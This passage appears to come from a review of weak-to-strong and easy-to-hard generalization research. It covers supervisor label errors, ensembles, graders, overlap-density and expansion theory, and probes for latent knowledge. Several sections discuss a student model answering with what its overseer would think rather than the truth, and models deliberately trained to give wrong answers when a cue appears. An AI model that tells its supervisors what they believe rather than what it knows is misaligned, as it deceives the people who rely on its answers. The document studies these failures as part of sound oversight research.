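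How much of the supervisor's loss in accuracy passes to the student depends on the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the supervisor's accuracy on hard items is *s*, the ceiling is *c* and the PGR is *r*, the student's accuracy is *s* + *r*(*c* − *s*). With *r* fixed, each point the supervisor loses lowers the student's accuracy by 1 − *r* points. Suppose better classes would have raised the owner's accuracy on contracts from 70% to 80%. With a ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 50%, her model would have reached 85% instead of 80%, so it loses five points when she loses ten. But if the poor classes also cut the PGR to 25%, her model reaches only 75% and loses ten points, as many as she does.

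The PGR may fall because a supervisor that applies the rules of easy texts to hard ones makes consistent mistakes, which a student can learn. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the student improves at first, then stops improving at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

### A difficulty split between supervisor and student

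Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, built the chain out of language models:

| Model | Trains on | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Easy questions, correct labels | Labels hard questions |
| Student | Those hard questions, the supervisor's labels | Takes a test of other hard questions |
| Ceiling model, same size as the student | The same hard questions, correct labels | Takes the same test |

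To measure difficulty, they trained a small model on part of the data, tested it on the rest, and rotated the parts until it had answered every question. They counted the questions with the largest errors as hard. For comparison, they repeated everything with the questions divided at random.

On SciQ, a set of science questions in yes-or-no form, the small model was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The results for a Qwen student with 1.8 billion parameters were:

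| Supervisor | Split | Supervisor's accuracy | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Random | 60.2% | 64.6% | 84.2% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | Easy to hard | 36.4% | 40.7% | 76.0% | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 67.3% | 73.3% | 84.2% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | Easy to hard | 46.3% | 50.4% | 76.3% | 14% |

With the difficulty split, the supervisors' labels got worse, and the students also recovered a smaller share of the gap. The GPT-2 supervisor missed only 1.3% of its easy training questions, so its training error gave no indication that it would miss nearly two thirds of the hard ones.

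GPT-2 did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because the split used GPT-2's own errors to define "hard". Suppose some shortcut, such as matching words in the question and the answer, works for most SciQ questions but fails for a minority. GPT-2 learns the shortcut and gets the minority wrong, so those questions become the hard set. A new GPT-2 is then trained only on questions where the shortcut works and labels only questions where it fails. Agrawal and colleagues did not look for such a shortcut, but any regular error of GPT-2's would have this effect. SciQ probably exaggerates the harm, because real contracts don't consist only of sentences that the owner misreads.

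It also shows that a student can have a positive PGR and still answer most questions wrong, as the student in the second row does with a PGR of 11%.

### Combining several weak supervisors

Agrawal and colleagues tried to strengthen the second step of the chain with *boosting*, in which each new supervisor concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong. For the two datasets with written answers, their method works on tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds text. It trains a first supervisor on the easy questions, finds the answer tokens it gets wrong, and makes those tokens more likely to appear in the next supervisor's training sample. Supervisor *t* then gets a voting weight of

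α = log((1 − ε) / ε) + log(ε₀ / (1 − ε₀))

where ε is its error rate on the weighted tokens and ε₀ is the error rate of the same model before training. The weight is positive whenever training has helped. If the untrained model gets 60% of tokens wrong, a supervisor that gets 30% wrong has a weight of 1.25 and one that gets 50% wrong has a weight of 0.41. To label a hard question, the supervisors write one answer together. At each token, the method adds up their probabilities, multiplied by their weights, and draws the next token from the total.

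On SciQ, where they used an older form of boosting for yes-or-no answers, the student's accuracy rose by an average of 6.5% with the random split and 3% with the difficulty split. Those averages are too favorable because, for each pair of models, they include only the result from whichever number of supervisors gave the best student. On the difficulty split, all nine ensembles of GPT-2 supervisors they tried produced a slightly worse Qwen student than a single GPT-2 did.

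For a 2025 revision of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues chose the number of supervisors, up to five, with separate validation data. The supervisors were Qwen models with 3 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion. They also gave the student the correctly labeled easy questions. Accuracy on hard questions was:

| Model | ARC (school science) | Quartz (how one quantity affects another) |
|---|---|---|
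| Single supervisor | 43.0% | 81.0% |
| Ensemble of supervisors | 45.8% | 82.0% |
| Student, correct easy labels only | 45.4% | 82.5% |
| Student, easy labels plus single supervisor's hard labels | 45.4% | 83.3% |
| Student, easy labels plus ensemble's hard labels | 46.7% | 85.7% |
| Student, correct hard labels | 51.2% | 87.5% |

The ensemble improved the student by 1.3 points on ARC and 2.4 on Quartz. For a third dataset, of mathematics questions, the paper gives the single supervisor's accuracy as 33% in one place and 50% in another, so its reported gains there are hard to trust.

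On ARC, the single supervisor's labels added nothing to what the student had already gained from easy questions. The PGR was still 29%, because the student generalized better than its supervisor from easy questions to hard ones. A good PGR in this setup can therefore come entirely from easy-to-hard generalization. With the random split, the PGR was about 50% on both datasets, compared with 29% and 35% when supervisors were trained only on easy questions.

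Boosting is limited in this chain because every supervisor learns from the same easy questions, so concentrating on errors means concentrating on the hardest of the easy ones. If five of the owner's classmates marked her contracts and voted, most of their slips would cancel out, but all five would misread *actualmente* if their textbook never covered it.

### How much of the loss gets through

The 2024 experiments with Pythia, a family of small open models, allow each step to be estimated separately. A supervisor with 1.4 billion parameters scored 69.6% on Quartz with the random split and 59.7% with the difficulty split. The same model scored about 66% on the hard questions when trained on hard questions. So of the ten points it lost, three or four came from the questions being harder and six or seven from its easy training. In a separate comparison in the same paper, apparently from a single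 run, the loss from easy training was smaller, at 3.4 points.

Its student, with 2.8 billion parameters, lost 5.5 points, from 67.9% to 62.5%, while the ceiling hardly changed. The student's loss was a little over half of the supervisor's. Agrawal and colleagues write that PGR was significantly lower with the difficulty split, which is true of the SciQ results above, but not here. PGR was about 20% with the difficulty split and negative with the random split, where the student did worse than its supervisor. PGR is unstable when the supervisor is only four points below the ceiling, as it was with the random split.

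These experiments also fill three cells of the two-by-two design, with "hard" in place of "all difficulties". For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on hard Quartz questions, they are:

| | Trained on hard questions | Trained on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 73.2% | 66.8% |
| Weak labels | 62.5% | Not measured |

The figure for correct easy labels comes from the single-run comparison, in which correct hard labels gave 70.4%. Training on easy problems therefore lowered the score by about 3.6 points, while weak labels lowered it by 10.7. The owner's model would do better with her reliable marks on emails than with her poor marks on contracts. Correct easy labels also did better than weak labels for the next two smaller Pythia students on Quartz. On ARC, all the Pythia models were close to guessing, so their results don't support any conclusion.

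Filling the missing cell would require training a student on the supervisor's labels for easy questions. A supervisor trained on easy questions should make few errors on new ones, so that student might also score nearly 67%. Weak labels for hard questions would then lower the score by 10.7 points, while weak labels for easy questions would barely lower it, and the joint loss would be much smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. The filtered chess puzzles in *Trust Functions* gave an interaction with the same sign for the same reason.

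### Graders trained on easier mathematics

A supervisor can also grade the student's attempts instead of supplying answers. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a dataset of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained a solver and a grader on levels 1 to 3, using correct solutions, and then applied the grader to attempts at every level. They used Llemma 7B and 34B, which are open models for mathematics. One kind of grader judges whether the final answer is right, another judges every step, and a third does both.

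The simplest use of a grader is to choose among many attempts at the same problem. *Majority voting* uses no grader and picks the most common final answer. *Weighted voting* adds up the grades of the attempts that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose four attempts reach the same wrong answer with an average grade of 0.2, and three reach the right answer with an average grade of 0.5. The wrong answer wins the majority vote by 4 to 3, but the right answer wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.8.

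Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems. With a grader and 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34B solver scored 52.5% on a test of all five levels. With majority voting over 256 attempts, it scored 46.0%, and a solver trained on all five levels scored only 46.4%. A 7B grader also improved the results of a 34B solver, which is the closest of these experiments to weak-to-strong supervision.

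Sun and colleagues found a similar result for programming. They trained a 34B Code Llama solver and a grader on introductory problems only. Choosing the best of 16 attempts instead of taking a single one raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%. On competition problems, the hardest level, it raised the number solved from zero to three out of 100.

They then used the grader as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that its mistakes on hard problems could become the solver's. For problems at levels 1 to 3, the solver also got a reward for correct final answers. For levels 4 and 5, it got only the grader's opinion. They compared several training methods, including PPO, which grades new attempts as training goes on, and an iterated form of DPO, which trains the solver to prefer better-graded attempts to worse ones. The 7B solver's accuracy with one attempt per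 problem was:

| Training | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| Worked solutions, levels 1 to 3 | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then PPO on levels 1 to 3, final answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Then PPO on all levels, with grader | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Or DPO on levels 1 to 3, with grader | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Or DPO on all levels, with grader | 49.6% | 10.7% |

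Sun and colleagues emphasize that the best of these models scored 34.0% overall, beating an earlier 33.0% from training on problems of every level. But nearly all of the improvement was on the easy problems. Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a difference of three problems out of about 262. They also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems, so someone had to know the answers to those problems.

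The fall to 10.7% amounts to eleven problems, a larger change than any of the gains. DPO slightly improved performance on hard problems when the grader judged only attempts at easy problems, but reduced it when the grader also judged attempts at hard ones. This result is expected from the causal chain, although PPO with the same kind of grader showed no such drop. The DPO result comes from one training run, and DPO on all levels may have failed for some other reason.

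Their data also fill three cells, though imperfectly. Training on correct solutions gave 13.7% on hard problems when the solutions covered all levels and 14.9% when they covered only easy levels, so easy-only training showed no loss. In the cell with weak labels at all levels, PPO scored 16.0% and DPO 10.7%, but both had correct final answers for the easy problems. No solver learned from the grader alone on easy problems. Also, no solver was trained by reinforcement learning with a comparable grader trained on all five levels, which would show how much of the harm came from training the grader only on easy problems.

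### Why grading might transfer further

Sun and colleagues start from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A person who could never have thought of a proof may still be able to follow it. They also point out that a grader can check a complex solution step by step. A hard problem may need fifteen steps where an easy one needs four, but many of the fifteen may be the kind of ordinary algebra the grader has already seen. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the steps, which is the solver's job.

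A grader can also be useful even if it is wrong quite often. Weighted voting also counts how often the solver reaches each answer, so the grader only has to give right answers somewhat higher grades than wrong ones. *Best-of-n*, which takes the attempt with the highest grade, relies on the grader more, and it did worse than weighted voting. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may have picked attempts that the grader overrated. The more attempts a solver makes, the more likely one of them contains a mistake that the grader misses. Reinforcement learning relies on the grader even more, because it trains the solver to produce more of what the grader grades highly.

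The argument from steps is weaker for tasks that don't divide into steps. Each sentence of a contract may look correct to the owner even though two clauses use the same term with different meanings. A grader trained on easy problems might also be able to judge every step of a hard proof except the one that contains a new idea. And we can't tell from any of this whether the grader judges correctness or similarity to the solutions that people marked correct.

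The mathematics test in *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains the network that checks the labels on easy problems and applies it to harder ones. The checker made errors on the hardest problems, but it was still more useful for choosing labels than the weak model's own confidence. For the student with 4 billion parameters, training on the answers the checker chose recovered 93% of the benefit of correct labels, compared with 82% for the weak model's most confident answers. For the 8-billion-parameter student, choosing by confidence recovered 79%, which was worse than using no filter. The tests cover weak and correct labels on olympiad problems, but include no student trained on the easier MATH problems with either kind of label.

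### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues studied the same chain with other kinds of shift. They define a shift by how much worse a model does on new data than on old, which would include a shift to harder problems, but none of their datasets is sorted by difficulty. Their supervisors went from clear photographs to corrupted ones, or to a new camera location, hospital, time period, group of reviewers or type of preference, or to another country's medical exam.

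The corrupted photographs come closest to a difficulty shift, since they are harder for every model. The supervisor was AlexNet, trained on ordinary images, and the student trained and took its test on corrupted ones. In one version of the experiment, the results included:

| Images | Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 56% | 64% | 74% |
| Altered color saturation | 46% | 60% | 44% |
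| JPEG compression | 38% | 53% | 10% |
| Altered contrast | 9% | 52% | 3% |
| Glass blur | 11% | 31% | −9% |

Averaged over two versions, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions. PGR fell almost steadily as the supervisor's accuracy fell, so the student was least able to correct its supervisor when the supervisor was least accurate. On images with altered contrast, a student that could have reached 52% accuracy reached only about 10%. Nearly all of the supervisor's loss carried over to the student, compared with about half for the Pythia models on Quartz.

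The results were less bad for shifts that occur naturally. Jeon and colleagues report these accuracies, or for the last row, how often a judge preferred the model's responses:

| Data | What changed | Supervisor | Ordinary student | RAVEN student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue scans | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
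| Satellite images | Period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Product reviews | Reviewers | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| Medical exams | India to United States | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| Chatbot responses | Helpfulness to harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

The ordinary student did worse than its supervisor only on the satellite images, but on the other two image datasets it recovered very little.

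RAVEN is their remedy. It uses several supervisors, usually three that differ only in the random numbers at the start of their training. The student first trains on the examples where all the supervisors agree, which Jeon and colleagues call easy samples. It then trains on everything, using a weighted average of the supervisors' labels, and the weights change along with the student. If *C*ᵢ measures the student's disagreement with supervisor *i*, and θᵢ is that supervisor's weight, the training loss is

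L = θ₁*C*₁ + θ₂*C*₂ + θ₃*C*₃

with weights that add up to one. The loss falls when weight moves to the supervisor with whom the student disagrees least. Without the first stage, this could simply reward whichever supervisor happened to resemble the untrained student.

In most cases, the student gave the largest weight to the most accurate supervisor, though it had no correct labels. On the three natural image datasets, average PGR rose from 2% with one supervisor to 10% with three equally weighted supervisors and 16% with RAVEN. More than half of the gain came from having three supervisors, before any reweighting.

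RAVEN depends on at least one supervisor handling the new data better than the others. Jeon and colleagues found that supervisors differed more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so RAVEN could favor the more accurate ones. Supervisors may not differ this way when the new data is harder, because those with the same easy training may share their errors. If the owner and two classmates all misread *actualmente*, RAVEN would treat sentences containing that word as easy and train on them first.

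The main experiments fill only two cells, weak and correct labels on the new kind of data. Filling the other two would require training students on the old kind of data and testing them on the new. Of these, the cell with correct labels would be more useful to the owner, because she could use it to decide whether to give the model the material she knows or start marking the material she doesn't.

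## Mathematical models of learning hard patterns from weak labels

Some texts mix material the import-firm owner knows with material she doesn't. For example, a supplier may quote a contract clause and then explain it in plain words. She can use the explanation to judge the translation. Her model can also read the clause, so it may learn from her mark what a correctly translated clause looks like.

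Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization through the Data-Centric Lens*, built a mathematical model around such mixed examples. Each input has an easy part and a hard part. The weak teacher can use only the easy part, while the strong student can use both. Since either part may or may not contain a useful pattern, there are four kinds of input:

| Kind | Easy pattern | Hard pattern | Example | Teacher's labels |
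|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | Yes | No | Short email | Mostly right |
| Overlap | Yes | Yes | Clause with a plain explanation | Mostly right |
| Hard-only | No | Yes | Clause on its own | Unreliable |
| Neither | No | No | Illegible scan | Unreliable |

The teacher's error rate is ε₁ on easy-only and overlap points and a much higher ε₂ on the rest. *Overlap density* is the share of the data that are overlap points. A student can learn a pattern from noisy labels only if they have some relation to the truth, and the teacher's labels on hard-only points are close to guesses. Shin and colleagues therefore argue that the student learns the hard pattern from the overlap points alone, however large the rest of the dataset is. It can then use the pattern on hard-only points too.

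They tested this in a simulation with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only points, adding overlap points five at a time. The student improved on its teacher mostly on hard-only test points. On easy-only points, the noisy labels made the student worse than its teacher when there were few overlap points, but it caught up as they added more.

They also used the same Qwen and Llama models as EleutherAI, on 19 language datasets. They could not directly observe which questions contain both kinds of pattern, so they estimated it. They first set aside the questions on which the teacher had low confidence, treating them as hard-only. Among the rest, they classed those most similar to the hard-only questions as overlap points. Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap points in the training set, on some datasets from below the teacher's level to near the strong ceiling. But the overlap points probably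 replaced some low-confidence questions, which would also have made the labels cleaner. The simulation isolates the mechanism better, though only in data designed to have it.

### What an easy-data filter removes

Suppose the owner marks 1,000 translations: 550 emails, 200 clauses with explanations and 250 bare clauses. She marks 95% of the emails and explained clauses correctly and guesses on the bare clauses, so she marks 70% of all clauses correctly. By the rule of thumb *N*(2*q* − 1)², her marks on the explained clauses are worth 200 × 0.9² = 162 correct marks for learning legal Spanish, and her marks on the bare clauses are worth none.

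Suppose also that the model needs the equivalent of 100 correctly marked clauses to learn legal Spanish. If it learns, it judges 86% of bare clauses correctly, and if not, it guesses. Either way it judges 95% of explained clauses correctly. On a test with the same mix of clauses, its score is 90% if it has learned legal Spanish and 70% if it hasn't. The table gives the scores, with the number of useful legal examples in brackets:

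| Training data | Correct labels | Owner's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90% (450) | 90% (162) |
| Emails and explained clauses | 90% (200) | 90% (162) |
| Emails and bare clauses | 90% (250) | 70% (0) |
| Emails only | 70% (0) | 70% (0) |

If the owner drops only the bare clauses, which she can't judge reliably, her labels go from 84% to 95% correct and the model still scores 90%. If she keeps only emails, her labels are also 95% correct, but the model's score falls to 70%, the same as her own, and the PGR drops from 100% to zero. Even if a professional translator corrected every email label, the score would not rise. Both filters would count as "training on easy data". A filter that kept half of the explained clauses would also fail, because it would leave the equivalent of only 81 correct legal examples.

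When the training data includes the explained clauses, the model scores 90% regardless of who marks the data or whether it also includes bare clauses. Without the explained clauses, easy-to-hard generalization fails when the model trains on correctly marked emails, and weak-to-strong generalization fails when it trains on emails and bare clauses marked by the owner. Both failures therefore have the same cause, a lack of overlap points, although the model never simulates the owner.

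The two effects do not compound, however. Without explained clauses, performance drops by 20 points whether the labels are weak, the bare clauses are left out, or both.

The owner could avoid filtering out overlap points by copying the detection method. She would set aside the passages she is unsure of, then, among the passages she can judge, keep those most similar to the ones she set aside. Shin and colleagues also describe choosing between data sources by sampling from each and gradually favoring those where the method finds the most overlap. When one source had 90% overlap and another had 10%, this produced better students than random sampling on some datasets but not all.

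### Why a student would learn the second pattern

On an overlap point, the easy pattern is enough to predict the teacher's label, so a student might not learn the hard one as well. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that ordinary gradient descent can learn both in a simplified image classifier, where each image contains two patches with signals and one with noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one.

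The hard signal can appear with a positive or negative sign. Because the weak model is linear, these cases cancel out, and the model does no better than chance on images with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can respond to both signs. It starts from random weights, and gradient descent can strengthen its response to the hard signal even when the easy signal already predicts the label.

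The proof requires images with both signals to outnumber hard-only images by a large factor. Given enough data, the student reaches almost zero test error while its predictions still differ from many of the teacher's labels. But when Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fit every label, its test error rose to nearly the teacher's. The images with both signals allowed the student to learn the hard signal, but did not stop it from later learning the teacher's mistakes.

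With less data, the student fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones. It may still generalize almost perfectly, or it may do badly, depending on the amount of data. So a student can fit the teacher's errors in the training set without repeating them on new images.

### Correcting labels and filling gaps

Shin and colleagues based their theorems on an earlier theory from Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a different group from the one that developed selective weak-to-strong training. The theory allows the teacher to leave some examples unlabeled, and separates two ways in which a student can improve on it:

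- *Pseudolabel correction* means that the student is more accurate than the teacher on the examples the teacher labels.
- *Coverage expansion* means that the student does well on the examples the teacher leaves unlabeled.

The owner's model would show pseudolabel correction, a form of weak-to-strong generalization, if it translated *actualmente* correctly despite her incorrect marks. It would show coverage expansion if it could judge contracts that she had skipped. Coverage expansion resembles easy-to-hard generalization if the skipped examples are harder, except that some labels on the other examples may be wrong.

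Both depend on a property called *expansion*. Each example has neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text. One set expands to another if the neighbors of every large enough group in the first include a large enough share of the second. The constant *c* sets that share relative to the group's share of the first set. If *c* is 0.8, the neighbors of a group containing half of the correctly labeled examples must include more than 40% of the mislabeled ones.

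Suppose the student also tends to give neighbors the same answer. To copy the teacher's mistake on one example, it would then have to get many correctly labeled neighbors wrong too, and training penalizes that. The same tendency helps the student on unlabeled examples that have labeled neighbors.

For examples that share the same true answer, let α be the teacher's error rate, which must be below 50%, and *d* how often the student disagrees with the teacher's labels. Let *r* be the share of examples to which the student gives a different answer from some neighbor. The bounds are:

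error on labeled examples ≤ *d* + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2α*r*/(1 − 2α)

error on unlabeled examples ≤ max(*q*, (*d* − *c*α)/(*c*(1 − 2α))) + (1 + α/(1 − 2α))*r*

Expansion only has to hold for groups larger than *q* that the student's possible answers could produce. The bounds also require the student to fit the weak labels fairly well and to answer most neighbors consistently.

| Term | In the bound for labeled examples | In the bound for unlabeled examples |
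|---|---|---|
| α | Teacher's error rate | The same |
| *d* | Student's disagreement with the weak labels | The same |
| *c* | Expansion from correctly labeled to mislabeled examples | Expansion from unlabeled to labeled examples, both right and wrong |
| *r* | Inconsistency on labeled examples | Inconsistency on unlabeled examples |

For example, if α and *d* are 10%, *r* and *q* are zero, and *c* is 0.5 in both bounds, each bound allows an error of up to 12.5%, so neither guarantees an improvement on the teacher's 10%. Raising *c* to 0.8 in both lowers the limits to 8% and about 3%. The guarantees can therefore improve together, but the theory does not require the two values of *c* to be similar.

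Lang and colleagues measured these quantities on film reviews. Their teacher called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. Its errors are the worst of five training runs:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
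| Teacher's error on labeled reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on labeled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on unlabeled reviews | 16% | 29% |
| Expansion, correctly labeled to mislabeled | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Expansion, unlabeled to correctly labeled | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion, unlabeled to mislabeled | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The student did better on negative reviews in both respects, but two groups are too few to establish a correlation. Expansion from correctly labeled to mislabeled reviews was also higher for negative reviews, but expansion from unlabeled to correctly labeled ones was much lower. The teacher's error rate, which appears in both bounds, may explain the pattern more simply.

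A student that only counts words could fail in both respects at once. If it learned to look only for "incredible" and "horrible", it would in effect be a very simple simulator of the teacher, repeating every wrong label and having to guess on the unlabeled reviews.

In the conference version of the paper, Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition for correcting labels fails if the student can match the teacher on every labeled example. Such a student would give different answers to a correctly labeled example and its mislabeled neighbor, but the argument depends on consistent answers to neighbors. Expansion therefore depends on both the student and the data. A more flexible student may fit the weak labels better, which lowers *d*, but it may also be better at copying mistakes, which lowers *c*.

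### Overlap points in both guarantees

Shin and colleagues apply this theory to hard-only points, whose useful neighbors are overlap points. For a student that always answers neighbors consistently, their bounds are:

error on labeled hard-only points ≤ *d*ₕ + ε₂ − 2*c*ε₂(1 − *d*₁)

error on unlabeled hard-only points ≤ max(*q*, *d*₂/(*c*(1 − ε₁)))

Here *d*ₕ is the student's disagreement with the teacher on labeled hard-only points, *d*₂ is its disagreement on overlap points, and *d*₁ is its disagreement on just the overlap points that the teacher labels correctly.

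Suppose the teacher guesses on hard-only points and is wrong on 5% of overlap points. A student that disagrees with the teacher only when the teacher is wrong has *d*ₕ = 50%, *d*₁ = 0 and *d*₂ = 5%. If *c* is 0.9 in both bounds and *q* is zero, the student's error is at most 10% on labeled hard-only points and at most about 6% on unlabeled ones. If *c* is 0.5, these limits rise to 50% and about 11%. A weaker connection between overlap and hard-only points therefore removes the guarantee of pseudolabel correction but only weakens the guarantee of coverage expansion.

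This is the clearest theoretical case for a shared cause in the data. Both guarantees require that the student agree with the teacher on overlap points and that hard-only points have overlap points as neighbors. Neither formula includes overlap density, because the bounds describe a student that has already finished training. Density matters during training, since a student with very few overlap points may never learn the hard pattern.

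### When pretraining supplies the hard pattern

The owner's model may already know legal Spanish before she marks anything. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze this situation with a target that depends on two perpendicular directions in the input:

*y* = σₑ(βₑ · *x*) + σₕ(βₕ · *x*)

The vectors βₑ and βₕ are the easy and hard directions, and σₑ and σₕ describe how the output changes along each. A direction is easy if the output has an overall upward or downward trend along it, as with σ(*z*) = *z*. With σ(*z*) = *z*² − 1, the output is the same for *z* and −*z*, so it has no overall trend and the first training step provides almost no information about the direction.

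The teacher starts from random weights and takes one training step on correct outputs. Moniri and Hassani prove that it learns something about the easy direction and, in the limit of large models and datasets, nothing about the hard one. The student has already partly learned the hard direction before it trains on the teacher's outputs. After one step on those outputs, it has also learned something about the easy direction and retains what it had learned about the hard one.

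They compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Reasoning is hard to learn, but many tasks need it, so pretraining can supply it. Vocabulary and grammar are simpler but specific to the language, so a weak teacher can supply them. The owner's marks may also only need to show her model what the task is. Emails could be enough for that, in which case removing the explained clauses would do little harm. This could be how Hase and colleagues improved results on hard questions with only eight or ten easy examples.

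But the theorem covers only a single step. Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the teacher's outputs can make the student forget the hard direction, but they do not prove when this happens. Those outputs contain no information about the hard direction, so they would not correct the student if it started to forget.

Their analysis also has no difficulty shift, because "hard" describes a direction, not a group of inputs. But the same reasoning might apply to correctly marked emails. If no email requires legal Spanish, the marks don't help the model retain it, and long training might erase it. Forgetting would then be another cause the two failures could share, again without a simulator. This would fit Kordi and colleagues' finding that training on easy questions sometimes made models worse at hard ones, although those models could have become worse for other reasons.

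Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the analysis to many training steps and many tasks. Their student starts without the direction for its new task, but with a small set of *s* dimensions in which that direction lies. It trains mostly on inputs from those dimensions, using a transformed version of the weak teacher's outputs. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as *s*^1.5. For *s* = 100, this is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even if the full input has 10,000 dimensions.

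Awano and Suzuki prove that the student largely keeps what it knows about other tasks, as long as those tasks have enough of the network's neurons. By contrast, a student that trains on correct outputs for the new task, using inputs spread across all dimensions, forgets tasks whose directions are similar to the new one. So a student trained on correct labels can forget more than one trained on weak labels. The proof is mainly about preserving abilities, because the teacher's errors limit the guaranteed accuracy on the new task.

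### A second concept that fits the overlap points

Some weak-to-strong gains have nothing to do with overlap points. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the prediction of numbers, measuring error by the average squared difference. They prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − student's disagreement with the teacher

For example, if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This bound holds if the student is the best fit to the teacher's outputs within a set of functions that includes the true one and every weighted average of any two functions in the set.

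This result does not divide inputs into easy and hard, and it covers only inputs like those in training. If the owner's model trained on emails, the result would guarantee an improvement on emails but not on contracts. Moniri and Hassani describe a similar gain, in which a teacher has fitted noise in its data and a student outperforms it just by penalizing large weights more strongly. A lack of overlap points can therefore damage easy-to-hard generalization while leaving some weak-to-strong generalization intact.

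The overlap theory also simplifies difficulty to only two levels, and Shin and colleagues list several levels of overlapping patterns as future work. A long proof may be hard because it combines many familiar steps, not because it contains a single pattern the teacher can't use.

A more serious omission for the shared-cause question is that the theory has no second concept that fits the overlap points equally well. In the theory, the student can use the hard part of an input only to predict the truth, but a language model could also use a clause to predict what the owner would think of its translation. The 190 explained clauses she marks correctly fit the truth and her opinion equally well, as do her correctly marked emails. Adding more such clauses would teach the model more legal Spanish, but would not show it whether to answer with the truth or with her opinion. Even if the model could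 work out the right answer for a bare clause, it might still give the owner's answer.

The expansion theory doesn't settle this either. If the model can predict every mark the owner makes, the condition for correcting labels fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Whether it copies her then depends on the inductive bias of its training.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) come closest to including a competing feature. Their inputs have a complex core feature that determines the label and a simpler one that determines whether the example belongs to a minority group. In photographs of cows and camels, the core feature is the animal and the simpler one is whether the background is typical. They prove that the student outperforms its teacher, given enough weakly labeled examples, if the minority group makes up the same share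 of both their training data. If the shares differ, the improvement tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, and it can disappear even with unlimited weak labels. If 10% of the teacher's photographs have unusual backgrounds, the squared difference is four times as large for a student with 50% as for one with 30%.

This theory covers both weak labels and a change in the data, but the simpler feature is not a competing definition of the correct answer. Both models can represent the truth, and the teacher errs because it has too little data. Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, which would not help if the student were confidently predicting what the teacher would answer.

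To test whether the model lacks overlap points or is simulating the owner, an experimenter could add explained clauses while keeping the accuracy of the marks and the size of the dataset the same. If the model lacks overlap points, it should get better at bare clauses, whether the marks come from the owner or a professional translator. If it is simulating the owner, it should improve little with either set of marks, and its mistakes on bare clauses should resemble hers.

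## Reading true answers from models trained to err on cue

A model might give the import-firm owner's answer even if its activations encode the correct meaning of *actualmente*, and its output alone would not show this. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer the same question in two ways, depending on a name in the prompt, and tested whether a linear probe could find the true answer in the activations.

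They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions. If the prompt named Alice, they trained the model on correct answers. If it named Bob, they trained it on the answers of a fixed wrong rule:

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this review positive? | Look for any of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Check whether it lies east of Greenwich |

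Bob's mistakes are simulable errors, as regular as the owner's misreading. Mallen and colleagues made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They labeled the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". Arithmetic problems counted as harder if the numbers were larger, geography questions if the cities were smaller, and language questions if a family of small models answered them badly.

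### Probes and AUROC

A linear probe gives each example a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the frozen model. The experimenter fits the weights *w* and the constant *b*, usually to labeled examples. Logistic regression chooses the weights that best predict the labels. Difference-in-means just subtracts the average activations for false examples from the average for true ones. Either can also use *contrast pairs*, in which the experimenter appends each possible answer to the question and gives the probe the activations from both versions. Two further methods, CCS and CRC, look for a direction that separates the two versions without using labels, except to decide which end of it means "true".

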